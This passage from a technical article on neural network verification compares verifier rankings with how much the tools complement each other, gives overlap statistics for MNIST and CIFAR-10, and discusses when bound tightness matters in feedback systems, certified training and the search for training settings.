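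Vibecheck is another example. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, combining several established bounds with MILP and a fast branch-and-bound solver. It placed second, which is evidence that good software engineering can matter as much as a new relaxation.

### How verifiers complement each other

A ranking also doesn't show which properties each tool decides. Two tools that each decide 50 of 100 properties may decide the same 50 or, between them, all 100. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, examined this overlap for eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers. They ran the tools with default settings, as an ordinary user might, whereas competition teams tune their tools to the benchmarks. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

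No verifier was best on every problem. König and colleagues measured each one's contribution partly by its Shapley value, the average number of additional problems solved when that verifier joins a group of others. A verifier with a modest total can have a high value if it solves problems that the others can't. They also found that, in the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other did not.

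König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives the overlap for ReLU networks with a permitted change of 0.012.

| Test problems | Total | Solved by at least one verifier | Of these, proved safe | Solved by every verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five CPU verifiers | 2,500 | 1,913 | 1,744 | 42 |
| MNIST, three GPU verifiers | 2,500 | 2,308 | 2,180 | 948 |
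| CIFAR-10, five CPU verifiers | 2,500 | 972 | 26 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, three GPU verifiers | 2,500 | 2,364 | 102 | 1,048 |

A single weak verifier can bring the last column close to zero, so a low number there does not prove that the other verifiers solve different problems.

The CIFAR-10 rows are a reason not to measure tightness by the number of solved problems. Of the 2,364 problems the GPU verifiers solved between them, only 102 were proofs of safety. The other 2,262 were violations, which an attack can find without any bounds. On MNIST, more than 90% of the solved problems were proofs. A tool with a good attack and a very loose bound could therefore do well on CIFAR-10 and badly on MNIST.

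### Where single-pass tightness still matters

Splitting makes the bound only as tight as the property requires. If the unsafe region of the |x| network is y ≥ 2.5, the first interval result, [0, 2], proves the network safe, so the verifier stops. That result cannot show whether the output reaches 1.5, so tightness still matters when users want a set they can check against later requirements.

Single-pass tightness also matters in feedback systems, where excess accumulates. If every step makes the set 10% too wide and the system neither enlarges nor shrinks that error, the set is 6.7 times too wide after 20 steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch and bound for such systems, splitting the region when a relaxation is too loose. Relaxing each piece separately is never looser than relaxing the whole region at once. But splitting every set in two at each of 20 steps produces about a million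 pieces, and merging them brings back some of the excess. A tighter bound at each step reduces the need to split.

Certified training needs a bound for every image in every round, which leaves no time for extensive splitting. Interval bounds currently give better training results than more precise ones, and Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the harder optimisation problems that precise bounds create. A bounding method for training should be judged by how tight its bounds become on the network that training produces.

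Kaulen and colleagues also used a fast, incomplete verifier to guide their search for training settings, because complete verification of every candidate network would take too long. They left complete verification for the final assessment. If the fast verifier's bound is much looser on some networks than on others, such a search could discard a robust network in favour of one that is merely easier to verify.
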